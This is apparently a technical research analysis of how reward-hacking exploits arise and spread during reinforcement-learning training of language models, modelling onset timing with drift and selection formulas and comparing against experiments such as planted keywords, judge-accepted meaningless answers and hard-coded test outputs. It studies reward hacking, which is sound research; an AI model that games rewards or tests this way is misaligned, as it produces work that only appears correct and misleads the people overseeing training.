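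Jia and Ouyang show that, with two actions, the total reward lost through inferior actions grows only logarithmically with time if the learning rate is below Δ/σ², where σ² is the variance of the rewards. In their model, this condition is equivalent to c > 1. In the example with η = 2, c is 10.6, so a large setback is very unlikely and the slow growth comes from the mean update.

*A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) gives a related bound in discrete time, without the diffusion approximation. If all logits start at zero, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learning rate is at most 0.5, a given action's logit has at most a 1% chance of falling below −11.5 at any point in 1,000 updates. This lower limit falls only logarithmically with the number of updates.

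#### Competition with a common honest solution

With more than two behaviours, the softmax update can make even the behaviour with the highest reward less likely relative to a more common one. Suppose a rare exploit earns 1.1, honest solutions earn 1.0 and failures earn 0. The exploit makes up 0.1% of answers and honest solutions 30%. The average reward is then about 0.30, so both have large positive advantages. But the average change in each logit is proportional to the behaviour's probability times its advantage, so one update raises the logit of honest solutions by 0.21η on average and that of the exploit by only 0.0008η.

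If failures share a single logit and we ignore noise, the exploit's probability falls to about 0.02% by the time honest solutions reach 99%. Its higher reward begins to matter only then. Starting from 0.02%, the exploit needs about 4.5 times as long to overtake honest solutions as it would have from 0.1%. Under a natural-gradient update, its probability would have grown relative to that of honest solutions from the first step.

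Noise can cause the same delay even when all actions start out equally likely. Lattimore's diffusion analysis considers this case with two good actions, nearly equal in reward, and many bad ones. While the bad actions disappear, the policy concentrates on one of the good ones, effectively at random because of the noise. If that is the slightly worse one, the best action is left with a very low probability and may stay there for the rest of the run.

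Lattimore proves that this happens with substantial probability unless the learning rate is at most of order Δ², where Δ is the difference between the two good actions. A sufficient condition for avoiding it in a run of n updates is

η ≤ Δ²/(8 ln(2n²))

For Δ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this is 8.6 × 10⁻⁵. The condition assumes one sampled action per update and rewards with a variance of 1, so it is much stricter than necessary for large batches. With only two actions, a learning rate slightly below Δ is enough. An exploit with a small advantage over honest solutions therefore becomes dominant much less reliably than one with the same advantage over failures alone.

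### The keyword-rarity experiment

Initial rarity should have very different effects under the natural-gradient and softmax updates, and Prime Intellect's planted-keyword experiments are a rough test of this. In these runs, the company asked Llama 3.2 1B for a story about an ancient forest, without the formatting rules of its other experiments. It rewarded a different hidden keyword in each run and counted the steps until half of the stories contained it.

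If we ignore noise and assume that every other story earns the same reward, we can calculate this time from the growth law. With a constant reward gap, growth is proportional to p(1−p) for the natural gradient and to [p(1−p)]² for the plain softmax update. Rad and colleagues derive an intermediate law, [p(1−p)]^(3/2), for a softmax update whose advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Integrating from the starting probability p₀ to one half gives times proportional to

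- ln((1−p₀)/p₀) for the natural gradient,
- (1−2p₀)/√(p₀(1−p₀)) for the normalised softmax,
- 2 ln((1−p₀)/p₀) + (1−2p₀)/(p₀(1−p₀)) for the plain softmax.

We, not Prime Intellect, calculated the last three columns of the table from these formulas. We set the speed of each law to match the 11 steps observed for "forgotten".

| Keyword | Initial frequency | Observed steps to 50% | Natural gradient | Normalised softmax | Plain softmax |
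|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 63 | 220 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 87 | 421 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when its run ended at step 100, so it would probably have passed 50% soon afterwards. For all the other words, the plain softmax law predicts a rise that is far too slow. The natural-gradient law is right for "midnight" but predicts much too fast a rise for the three rarest words. The normalised softmax law is the closest overall, with errors of up to 50%.

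No growth law that depends only on a word's current probability could fit all five results well. Under such a law, "copper" would need one step to grow from 0.31% to 0.47%, where "ocean" started, while "Tuesday" would need more than 55 steps to grow from 0.16% to 0.31%. Either the words differ in how easily the model learns to use them, or chance affected the runs, or the initial frequencies are inaccurate.

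The initial frequencies are imprecise. All match multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect counted words in 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One occurrence in 640 stories is compatible with a true frequency between 0.004% and 0.87%, and three occurrences with 0.1% to 1.4%, so the order of the three rarest words is uncertain.

This uncertainty is too small to make the natural-gradient law fit. At the speed set by "forgotten", "ocean" would have taken 44 steps only if its initial frequency had been about 0.005%, and it then almost certainly would not have appeared three times in 640 stories. The normalised softmax law requires initial frequencies of 0.6% for "ocean" and "copper" and 0.12% for "Tuesday", all within the margin of error. For "midnight" it requires 3.4%, slightly more than ten occurrences in 640 stories would suggest.

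The intermediate law is a fair description of these five single runs, but they don't establish that the model followed it for the reason Rad and colleagues give. Their derivation uses the standard deviation of a very large group. In small groups, a rare keyword is usually absent, so the expected standard deviation is proportional to p instead of √p, and the growth of rare words is again proportional to p². With groups of 16, the predicted time for "Tuesday" rises from 87 to about 270 steps. Prime Intellect doesn't give the group size for these runs, and its software doesn't divide by the standard deviation by default.

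Slow growth after the keyword's first occurrences explains the delay for rare words better than Prime Intellect's explanation, an early "search" phase in which the model has yet to produce the keyword. With 128 stories per batch, the expected wait for the first occurrence is 5.4 steps for "Tuesday", 3.0 for "copper" and 2.2 for "ocean". These waits can't account for a difference of more than 50 steps between "Tuesday" and "copper", unless the true frequency of "Tuesday" was far below the measured one.

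The company also concludes that no level of rarity is safe, because training amplified even "Tuesday". In the simple natural-gradient model, a group-average baseline does prevent the loss of a behaviour that always earns more than its competitors. But an exploit must appear before training can amplify it. If the exploit's probability stays constant, a run of 100 steps with 128 rollouts each (12,800 in total) has an even chance of sampling it at least once when that probability is 0.0054%, and a 1.3% chance when it is one in a million.

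## How optimizers and training settings change the effective population size

The effective step h in the formula N_e = B/(h²v) depends on the optimizer, the batch size and the number of updates per batch, as well as the learning rate η that developers choose. B can be smaller than the nominal batch size because some settings reduce the number of independent rollouts in a batch.

### Adam and the square-root rule

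Plain gradient descent multiplies the batch gradient by η, so h is proportional to η and doesn't depend on B. Adam first divides each parameter's gradient by an estimate of its root mean square over recent steps.

Suppose that for some parameter, the gradient from a single rollout has mean g and standard deviation σ. The average over B rollouts has the same mean and a standard deviation of σ/√B, so Adam divides by about √(g² + σ²/B). If the batch is small compared with the gradient noise scale, noise dominates this expression and the divisor is close to σ/√B. One step then has

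mean = η√B · g/σ

standard deviation = η

The noise in a step is about η at any batch size, while the mean step grows with √B. We can therefore write h = cη√B, where c depends on the model and the task, which gives

s = cη√B · Δ

N_e = 1/(c²η²v)

N_e s = √B · Δ/(cηv)

Batch size no longer appears in N_e. A larger batch still reduces the role of chance, but only by strengthening selection, and η/√B replaces η/B.

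The table shows the effect of increasing the batch from 256 to 1,024 rollouts for a behaviour with Δ = 0.1 and v = 1. A unit of learning is again an increase of 1 in average log-odds.

| Setting | h | N_e | s | N_e s | Rollouts per unit of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 256, either optimizer | 0.1 | 25,600 | 0.01 | 256 | 25,600 |
| B = 1,024, gradient descent, same η | 0.1 | 102,400 | 0.01 | 1,024 | 102,400 |
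| B = 1,024, Adam, same η | 0.2 | 25,600 | 0.02 | 512 | 51,200 |
| B = 1,024, gradient descent with 4η or Adam with 2η | 0.4 | 6,400 | 0.04 | 256 | 25,600 |

At a fixed learning rate η, quadrupling the batch size quadruples N_e s under gradient descent but only doubles it under Adam. To return N_e s to its original value, η must be four times as large under gradient descent (the linear scaling rule) and twice as large under Adam (the square-root scaling rule).

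*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), which introduced the gradient noise scale, contains the noise argument for the square-root rule. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues gave the rule a rigorous basis in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022). In their simplest case, with a constant mean gradient g, k steps move a parameter by kη√B · g/σ on average, with variance kη². If B quadruples and η doubles, a quarter as many steps give the same mean and variance. For Adam in general, they prove that runs rescaled in this way approximate the same stochastic differential equation, provided noise dominates the gradient and Adam's averaging constants change too.

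Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) tested the rule in reinforcement learning on 16 video games in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*. They reduced the batch by a factor of 256 and adjusted the step size and several other settings. The average final normalised score differed by only 0.052 between the largest and smallest batches. Without the step-size adjustment, training became highly unstable at the smallest batches.

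The derivation gives every behaviour the same h only if Adam's divisors are in similar proportion for the parameters that matter to each. A parameter whose gradient is zero unless the batch contains an exploit is an extreme case, because most parameters affect many behaviours. With common averaging constants (0.9 for the gradient and 0.99 for its square), the first exploit moves this parameter by a total of about 10η over the following steps, whatever the exploit's advantage.

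*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard deviation of Adam's divisors was 22 times smaller in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. However, the divisors themselves were also smaller, and Adam's departure from gradient descent depends on their relative differences. Stronger evidence that the two optimizers behave similarly in reinforcement learning is that plain gradient descent, with a much larger learning rate, matched Adam on mathematics for three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Comparing batch sizes under both optimizers would therefore be a practical test of the two scaling rules.

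### Measured scaling in language-model training

Li and colleagues tested the square-root rule directly in their GRPO runs on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Starting from η = 10⁻⁶ at 1,024 rollouts per update, they scaled η with √B and counted the rollouts needed to reach about 77% on two years of a mathematics competition:

| Rollouts per update | η (× 10⁻⁶) | Updates to target | Rollouts to target |
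|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.7 | 200 | 102,000 |
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 120 | 123,000 |
| 2,048 | 1.4 | 60 | 123,000 |
| 8,192 | 2.8 | 15 | 123,000 |
| 16,384 | 4.0 | 12 | 197,000 |
| 32,768 | 5.7 | 6 | 197,000 |
| 2,048, η not increased | 1.0 | 100 | 205,000 |

Training took the same number of rollouts at batch sizes from 1,024 to 8,192 rollouts per update, as the rule predicts. When the batch doubled and η did not change, training took 67% more rollouts, or as little as 50% more allowing for the gaps between evaluations. This is closer to the 41% increase predicted by the noise-dominated Adam formula than to the 100% predicted by the gradient descent formula.

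The formula also predicts that the rule will break down at large batches, because g then contributes to Adam's divisor and h grows more slowly than η√B. When g is included in the divisor, the number of rollouts per unit of learning under square-root scaling is proportional to √(B + noise scale). The gradient lengths in these runs imply a noise scale of roughly 30,000 rollouts, so the same amount of learning should take 22% more rollouts at a batch of 16,384 than at 1,024, and 42% more at 32,768. The observed increase was 60% in both cases, but these counts are coarse because the runs took only 12 and 6 updates. In PPO runs on another model, learning curves matched for batches of 256 to 2,048 rollouts and diverged at 4,096.

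These experiments measure average progress. They show that h changes with B roughly as expected, but not how much an individual behaviour varies between seeds.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* expresses gradient noise as the angle between a batch gradient and the true gradient. For an unbiased method, the expected cosine of this angle is approximately 1/√(1 + ν/B), where ν is the noise scale and B is the batch size. With ν = 30,000 and B = 1,024, it would be 0.18, so a single update points mostly in a random direction. PPO's second model, the critic, reduces this noise but adds some bias. On mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO needed at least 1,024 rollouts per batch to outperform the version of PPO that relied most on the critic.

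*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared groups of 4 to 32 rollouts on 7-billion-parameter models. For the same number of unique samples, the models learned most with groups of 32, but these used eight times as many rollouts as groups of 4. The best group size also depended on the compute budget.

### Momentum and learning-rate schedules

Adam also averages the gradient itself over recent steps, which is called momentum. With the usual constant of 0.9, a batch contributes 10% of its gradient to the current step, 9% to the next, and so on, adding up to 100%. Over a long period, momentum leaves both h and N_e unchanged. It reduces the variance of a single step by a factor of 19, but successive steps share much of the same noise, so the accumulated variance is the same. Calculating N_e from the variance of one step would therefore give a value 19 times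 too high.

The version of momentum that Mukherjee and colleagues added to gradient descent adds each new gradient at full strength to a fraction of the previous total. If that fraction is 0.9, each gradient eventually contributes ten times as much to the parameter change as it would without momentum. For the same η, h is then ten times larger, N_e is a hundred times smaller and N_e s is ten times smaller.

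They also found that the cosine between Adam's accumulated momentum and the next gradient was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. They suggest that the policy changes its own training data, so old gradients soon point in the wrong direction. Noise alone could also bring the cosine close to zero. If batches were 60 to 2,000 times smaller than the noise scale, the range measured in *Two Clocks*, the expected cosine would be about 0.06 to 0.002, even if the true gradient never changed.

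Most runs also vary η over time, which changes N_e. Genetic drift accumulates according to the average of 1/N_e, as in a natural population whose size fluctuates, and 1/N_e is proportional to η². A cosine schedule that falls from its peak to zero has an average η of 1/2 of the peak and an average η² of 3/8 of the peak squared. The run therefore has half the selection and three eighths of the drift variance of a run at constant peak η, if p(1−p) and the advantages are the same. An exploit that first appears when η has fallen to a tenth of its peak is less likely to be lost, but it grows a tenth as fast and may not spread before training ends.

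*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that with a batch size of 64, a constant learning rate made the policy collapse immediately with every method tested. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10% of training, then lowering it with cosine decay, prevented the collapse. The gradual increase probably mattered more than the decay, since the collapse was immediate. The paper contrasts this result with an earlier report that constant learning rates are stable with large batches. The difference is consistent with small batches having more noise per unit of learning.

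### Several updates on one batch

Some training code makes several passes over each batch. If it makes E small updates on the same B rollouts, the policy moves about E times as far, but the sampling errors are the same each time and add up in one direction. The effect is that of a step of Eh with the same B:

N_e = B/(E²h²v)

N_e s = BΔ/(Ehv)

For 256 rollouts with h = 0.1, Δ = 0.1 and v = 1, four passes over the same batch reduce N_e from 25,600 to 1,600 and N_e s from 256 to 64. Four updates on fresh batches would move the policy just as far but leave N_e s at 256. Hilton and colleagues similarly call repeated passes over a very small batch redundant, apart from their effect on the learning rate.

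Splitting a batch into parts and updating once on each part has the same effect on N_e s as reusing the batch. If a run collects 1,024 rollouts and makes four updates, each on 256 of them, then B = 256.

#### Clipping

The clipping described earlier limits how much repeated updates on one batch change the policy. It doesn't affect the first update, however large the step.

Rad and colleagues show in appendix F that clipping doesn't change the leading term of the mean update. Weighting rollouts by the ratio of new to old probability changes the mean only by terms of order η², and if η is small enough, no ratio moves far enough from 1 for clipping to act. Their proof uses a separate logit for each behaviour, so a small change in the logits changes every behaviour's probability by a small percentage, even a rare one's. Under a natural-gradient update, however, the percentage change from one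 sampled exploit is proportional to 1/p, so an η small enough to avoid clipping for common behaviours can be much too large for a rare one.

Suppose an exploit has a probability of 0.1% on prompts where everything else fails, and each batch contains 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each. The algorithm divides by the standard deviation and spreads a total step of h = 0.1 over many small updates. Without clipping, sampling the exploit once would multiply its probability by 2.5. If clipping stops the increase at the common limit of 20%, the exploit's average growth falls from 39% to 4.5% per batch, while N_e rises from about 1,700 to about 140,000. The exploit then spreads more slowly, but chance has less influence on the result because the product N_e s is about ten times larger.

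This calculation treats the exploit as a single token. Clipping applies to each token separately, so if the exploit depends on five uncertain tokens, its probability can increase by a factor of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Clipping would then make almost no difference in this example.

Random rewards can help reveal effects of clipping outside the small-step case. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models on rewards unrelated to the answers. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the policy gradient more closely, but changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another, which could be due to noise as well as clipping. In a simpler test with two equally good options, GRPO favoured the one that was more likely at the start, as expected from the clipping bias described earlier.

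### Rollouts that add little information

Survey statisticians correct for correlated samples, such as rollouts for the same prompt, by dividing the sample size by a "design effect", which gives

effective batch size = B/(1 + (G−1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two rollouts for the same prompt. If ρ is zero, all B rollouts count. If it is 1, only the number of prompts counts.

For the earlier exploit that made up 0.1% of all rollouts but occurred on only 1% of prompts, ρ is 0.099. With groups of 16, the design effect is the 2.5 found earlier, so 1,024 rollouts are equivalent to 412 independent ones. With groups of 64, the design effect is 7.2, and 1,024 rollouts are equivalent to only 141 independent ones.

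These figures apply to counting exploits. N_e depends instead on the correlation between contributions to the update, which the group baseline reduces. In groups of 16 where all other answers fail, clustering multiplies the variance of the update by 1.9 if the algorithm only subtracts the average, and by 0.9 if it also divides by the standard deviation. But in the second case, clustering also reduces the mean update by about a third. The standard formula therefore overstates the noise in GRPO, at least in this example.

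The correlation seems to be small for the gradient as a whole. If ρ were 0.1, groups of 16 would produce gradients about 20% longer than groups of 8 with the same total number of rollouts, but the lengths were similar in the matched comparisons by Li and colleagues. A rare exploit could still be strongly clustered without noticeably changing the total length, because it would contribute little to it.

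#### Groups with identical rewards

Because groups with identical rewards have no effect, only a fraction f of the batch changes the model. If the average still includes the other groups, their zero advantages are already part of s and v. What matters is what the algorithm does with these groups:

- If it drops them and averages over the rest, gradient descent takes a step 1/f times as large. N_e s falls by a factor of f. Under Adam, the constant factor cancels and nothing changes.
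- If it also samples more prompts until the batch is full, it uses 1/f times as many rollouts. Under gradient descent, s rises by 1/f and N_e s stays the same. Under Adam, both s and N_e s rise by 1/√f.

With f = 1/4, refilling the batch therefore doubles N_e s under Adam. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) likewise describes refilling as similar in effect to a larger batch size.

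Filtering prompts by their estimated pass rate before training can weaken selection for exploits. *SPEED-RL* (2025) notes that prompts with a pass rate of exactly 0% or 100% can be removed without affecting the gradient. But if a prompt has no passes in a few dozen rollouts, the model could still use a successful exploit in 0.1% of rollouts, and selection for an exploit is strongest on prompts that the model otherwise fails. Dropping a group after seeing its rewards does not weaken this selection, because a group with one successful exploit has unequal rewards and stays in the batch.

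### Estimating h and v from a training run

The learning rate is a poor guide to h when comparing a run that trains all of a model's weights with one that trains only low-rank adapters, which are small add-on matrices. Deng and colleagues trained adapters with η = 7 × 10⁻⁵ and 256 rollouts per update. Their η/√B was 33 times larger than that of *DeepSeek-R1*, but we can't tell from this which run had more genetic drift. During adapter training, h can also change while η stays constant, because each adapter is the product of two matrices and the effect of changing one depends on the current size of the other.

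If the logs record each rollout's advantage and whether it was an exploit, we can calculate Δ and v from their definitions, using the observed share of exploits as p.

The simplest way to estimate h is from how fast the exploit spreads. Under a natural-gradient update, its log-odds rise by hΔ per step on average. If an exploit goes from 1% to 50% in 40 steps, its log-odds rise by 4.6, or 0.115 per step. With an average Δ of 1, h would be 0.115. This estimate includes any transfer between prompts, and it is too high if we choose only runs where the exploit happened to spread quickly.

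A second method uses the random part of the updates. If batch t happens to contain many high-scoring exploits, the exploit should be slightly more common afterwards. Let

u = (1/B) · Σ Aᵢ(xᵢ − p)

for that batch. We can then regress the change in the exploit's observed frequency from batch t−1 to batch t+1 on u, and the slope is approximately h. Batch t itself has to be left out of the frequency change, because its sampling error is also part of u and would bias the slope downwards.

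This method needs a lot of data because each frequency comes from only one batch. The standard error of the estimate of h is about √(2/(nv)) for n steps, so with v = 1 we need 5,000 steps to estimate h to within 0.02. With v = 15, as for lone exploits, about 330 steps would be enough, though differences between prompts add noise. Deng and colleagues' dataset contains about 75,000 steps from 325 runs, enough for a standard error of 0.005 if h were the same throughout. Momentum spreads the effect of a batch over later steps, so with Adam the comparison should extend over perhaps 20 steps.

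Saved models allow a more precise measurement. Across exploits sampled from the old model, the average ratio of new to old probability is an unbiased estimate of p′/p. One can also repeat an update from the same saved model with different batches and follow each copy until momentum has faded. The variance of p′ across the copies then gives N_e.

To find out whether Adam is in its noise-dominated regime, we can use gradient lengths at two batch sizes. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* gives the estimators

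total noise = (|G_small|² − |G_big|²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big)

squared signal = (B_big|G_big|² − B_small|G_small|²) / (B_big − B_small)

and divides the first by the second to get the noise scale. Both need averaging over many batches before taking the ratio.

*SimHack*, a simulator by Deng and colleagues, fits a more detailed version of h to logged rollouts. For each prompt, it tracks the log-odds of correct answers and of hacks. It estimates how much a rewarded answer to one prompt shifts these log-odds on every other prompt, and it includes the learning-rate schedule and a fitted momentum constant.

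The simulator averages its update over rollouts and scales it with η, as in gradient descent, but omits the factor of √B that Adam should introduce. Increasing the rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64 should therefore double the real h but not the simulated one. Yet the simulator, fitted to runs with 16 rollouts per prompt, predicted the median onset to within 19% for runs with 32 and 8.5% for runs with 64. Either the step for exploits grew more slowly than √B in these runs, or other errors in the simulator compensated for the missing factor.

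## How much the onset of reward hacking should vary between seeds, and how much it does

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can start reward hacking at different training steps. If genetic drift causes this variation, its size should be predictable from the batch size, the effective step and the exploit's initial probability p₀. Comparing that prediction with repeated runs of the same recipe can show whether drift is large enough to explain the observed variation.

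### The spread that sampling noise predicts

Under a natural-gradient update, an exploit's log-odds start near −ln(1/p₀) and rise by hΔ per step on average. They reach zero when half of the rollouts are exploits, so the mean onset is about

ln(1/p₀)/(hΔ)

steps. Each step also adds sampling noise to the log-odds, with variance h²v/(B·p(1−p)). Along the average path from p₀ to one half, this adds up to about hv/(BΔp₀). A run whose log-odds are ahead by 1 reaches onset 1/(hΔ) steps early, so dividing by (hΔ)² gives the variance of the onset:

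variance = v/(hBΔ³p₀)

The relative spread, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is then

√(hv/(BΔp₀)) / ln(1/p₀)

The relative spread in onset time between seeds is proportional to √(h/B), where h is the learning rate and B is the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves it. Lowering the learning rate also reduces the relative spread, but it increases the standard deviation in steps because reward hacking takes longer to begin.

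For example, with p₀ = 0.16% and B = 128, as for Prime Intellect's rarest keyword, and with h = 0.05 and Δ = v = 1, the mean onset is 129 steps and the standard deviation is 10 steps, or 8% of the mean. Reducing B to 32 doubles the standard deviation to 20 steps. Half of the variance arises in about the first 14 steps, while the exploit's probability doubles from 0.16% to 0.32%.

#### Waiting for the first exploit

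These formulas assume that one sampled exploit changes p only slightly. If every exploit has the same advantage A, we can drop this assumption. At first, the model produces Bp₀ exploits per step on average. Each sampled exploit adds hA/B to p, and so adds hA to the expected number of exploits in every later step. Mathematicians call this a birth process with immigration. Its solution gives

variance = ψ′(r)/(hA)², with r = Bp₀/(hA)

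where ψ′ is the trigamma function, which is close to 1/r when r is large and 1/r² when r is small. For large r, this is the same as the earlier formula. For small r, the standard deviation is 1/(Bp₀), the average wait for the first exploit. With h = 0.05 and A = 1:

| p₀ | B | r | Mean onset | Standard deviation, small-noise formula | Standard deviation, birth process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 512 | 16 | 129 | 5 | 5 |
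| 0.16% | 128 | 4.1 | 131 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.16% | 32 | 1.0 | 140 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.001% | 128 | 0.026 | 950 | 125 | 780 |

In the last row, the model needs 780 steps on average to produce its first exploit and then about 170 more to reach onset. The wait for the first exploit accounts for most of the time to onset only if Bp₀ is far below hA, which is a stricter condition than Bp₀ being below one. In the second row, for example, a batch contains 0.2 exploits on average, but the five-step wait is a small part of the total. When r is near or below 1, the distribution of onset times has a long tail of late onsets.

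#### The plain softmax prediction

Under a plain softmax update, the mean onset is about 1/(ηΔp₀) for a rare exploit, and the relative spread is

√(ηv/(2BΔ))

The relative spread doesn't depend on p₀. A rarer exploit takes longer to become common, but the standard deviation of its onset grows in proportion to the mean. To compare with the earlier example, let η = 0.2, which gives an effective step of 0.05 when p is one half. The mean onset is then about 3,200 steps and the relative spread is 2.8%. The spread is small because each sampled exploit raises the log-odds by only 0.0016. The odds take about 440 sampled exploits to double, and by then the sampling noise has mostly averaged out.

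Varying the initial probability p₀ therefore distinguishes the two updates. Under the natural-gradient update, lowering p₀ from 1.6% to 0.16% delays the mean onset from 82 to 129 steps and doubles the relative spread, from 3.8% to 7.7%. Under the softmax update, the same change makes the mean onset nine times later but leaves the relative spread unchanged.

### Does onset depend on the initial probability as predicted?

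In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how the onset step depends on an exploit's initial rate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on mathematics problems, with another language model judging each answer. Such judges sometimes accept meaningless answers, like a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model to produce 14 of these patterns at chosen rates.

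They define a pattern's exposure as the expected number of rewarded responses of that type in a step of 256 responses. It equals 256 times the pattern's initial probability times the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. Twelve of their 36 main runs led to exploitation, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took off first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often took off first in only six.

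Their onset is the first evaluation at which wrong but accepted answers of one type have risen by at least five percentage points, provided that the rise persists at the next evaluation. Among the 12 runs, the onset step was proportional to exposure to the power −1.03, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset. For a fivefold range of exposures that starts at their lowest successful value, 1.92, the growth laws predict these exponents:

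| Growth law | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|
| Natural gradient | −0.5 |
| Normalised softmax | −0.9 |
| Plain softmax | −1.3 |

The observed exponent lies between those predicted by the two softmax laws, and the normalised softmax law also best fitted the keyword experiments. The comparison is approximate because acceptance rates differed between patterns, which affects both exposure and the strength of selection.

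Lyu and colleagues also counted 234 to 804 rewarded responses of the winning pattern before each onset. If onset required a fixed number of rewards K, and these arrived independently at a steady rate, the relative spread in onset time would be 1/√K, or 3.5% to 6.5%. Their experiment can't measure this spread directly because changing the seed also changed the starting policy. In six later runs, with only two patterns in the fine-tuning data, onset came at 0.62 to 0.73 times the step predicted from the earlier runs. That systematic difference is several times larger than the expected sampling noise.

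### Repeated runs in SimHack

For their main test, Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with eight recipes, using ten seeds for each. They then tried to predict the median onset of reward hacking for each recipe with SimHack, which they had fitted to ten runs of the smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

At each simulated step, SimHack samples from a multinomial distribution how many rollouts for each prompt in the batch are correct answers, hacks or other answers. It then updates the probabilities of these three outcomes deterministically from the normalised advantages. Each recipe also fixes the initial probabilities and the order of the prompts, so its 100 simulated runs differ only because of the sampling.

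SimHack's simulated median differed from the real one by 11.3% on average. For comparison, Deng and colleagues repeatedly split each recipe's ten real runs into two sets of five and used one set's median to predict the other's, with an average error of 23.5%. Five real runs also ranked the recipes less accurately than SimHack did, with a correlation of 0.67 against 0.85.

Part of SimHack's advantage is that 100 simulated runs give a more stable median than five real ones. Even a forecast equal to each recipe's true median would miss the median of five runs by about 17% on average here, if onsets were normally distributed. SimHack's error of 11.3% is lower than that, which may be partly luck and partly because the metric divides by the observed median and so penalises overestimates more. The low error is good evidence that the simulated medians have no large systematic error, but it doesn't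 show that the simulated runs vary as much as real ones.

#### From median errors to relative spread

The errors of the five-run forecasts contain indirect information about how much real runs vary. For a normal distribution, the medians of two independent sets of five differ by 0.60 standard deviations on average, so dividing the error by 0.6 gives a rough relative spread:

| Recipe | Rollouts per prompt | Error of five real runs | Approximate relative spread |
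|---|---|---|---|
| Random order 1 | 16 | 17% | 28% |
| Random order 2 | 16 | 28% | 46% |
| Hack-prone prompts first | 16 | 27% | 45% |
| Hack-prone prompts last | 16 | 45% | 74% |
| Easy prompts first | 16 | 9% | 15% |
| Random order 42 | 32 | 40% | 67% |
| Random order 42 | 64 | 22% | 37% |
| Random order 42, lower learning rate | 16 | 0% | unknown |

The zero in the last row probably means that none of the ten runs reached onset, rather than that all ten reached it at the same step. Deng and colleagues assign the final step as the onset of any run that never reaches it, so the error is zero when no run does. SimHack's error for this recipe is also zero. The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 7 × 10⁻⁵, which should delay onset by a factor of about 2.3. In earlier runs with the same model and batch size but the higher learning rate, the exploit took off after 80 to 100 steps, so the lower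 rate should move onset to about step 190 to 230. The average run of the 4-billion-parameter model lasted only 193 steps. Without this recipe, the average five-run error is 27%, which corresponds to a relative spread of about 45%.

The same scoring rule can distort other rows. If some runs of a recipe reach onset at step 90 and the rest never do, the median of five runs can be either step 90 or the final step, depending on the seeds. The 0.6 conversion would be inaccurate for that distribution. When the spread is large, dividing by a small observed median also inflates the error.

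#### Does a larger batch reduce the spread?

Increasing the rollouts per prompt from 32 to 64 lowered the estimated spread from 67% to 37%, a ratio of 0.55. If h, Δ and v stayed the same, the natural-gradient formula would predict a ratio of 0.71. For a lone exploit, the advantage also grows as √(G−1), which raises the predicted ratio to 0.84. If Adam also raises h in proportion to √B, the predicted ratio is 1.

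The data can't distinguish these predictions. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs has an error of about 24%, and estimates based on medians are less precise. The two 16-rollout recipes with random prompt orders differ only in that order, yet their estimated spreads, 28% and 46%, differ by almost as large a factor as those for 32 and 64 rollouts. A recipe with 16 rollouts, order 42 and the higher learning rate would have extended the comparison to a third batch size, but there isn't one.

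#### Is genetic drift large enough?

Given Qwen3-4B's initial hacking rate of 0.09% in this environment, B = 256 and a mean onset of 100 steps, the birth process predicts a relative spread of roughly 8%. If the exploits cluster on a few prompts strongly enough to reduce the effective batch size by a factor of 2.5, the prediction rises to 15%. That matches the spread for the recipe with easy prompts first but is well below the 28% to 74% for the other recipes.

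The initial hacking rate may be the wrong rate for this calculation. If only one in ten of the initial hacks were of a kind that spreads to other prompts, the relevant p₀ would be 0.009% and the predicted spread 44%. A second environment from Deng and colleagues, where the loophole is a weaker set of tests that the model can see, provides some support for this. Many early answers passed only the weaker tests because of ordinary mistakes. Answers that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer at first, but they eventually dominated training.

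Prompt order may also affect the spread by changing p₀. When hack-prone prompts come last, the first batches contain the prompts on which the exploit is rarest, and this recipe has the largest estimated spread. The spread is smaller when hack-prone prompts come first, as the formula predicts, though ten runs per recipe leave much uncertainty.

A more direct test would compare the spread of the 100 simulated onsets with that of the ten real ones. SimHack includes only the sampling noise, so if the real onsets varied more, other sources of variation would be the likely reason. Deng and colleagues plot both distributions but report numerical metrics only for the median and the 20th percentile.

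### What else differs between seeds

Changing the seed of a training program can change several things at once, and only the sampling of rollouts is genetic drift.

**Prompt order.** Changing the order changes which prompts the model sees while the exploit is still rare, and therefore how strong selection is at that stage. In the SimHack data, the recipe fixes the order, so it adds nothing to the spread among a recipe's ten runs. But when Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four prompt orders, real training with those orders reached onset 97% later on average than training with four ordinary ones.

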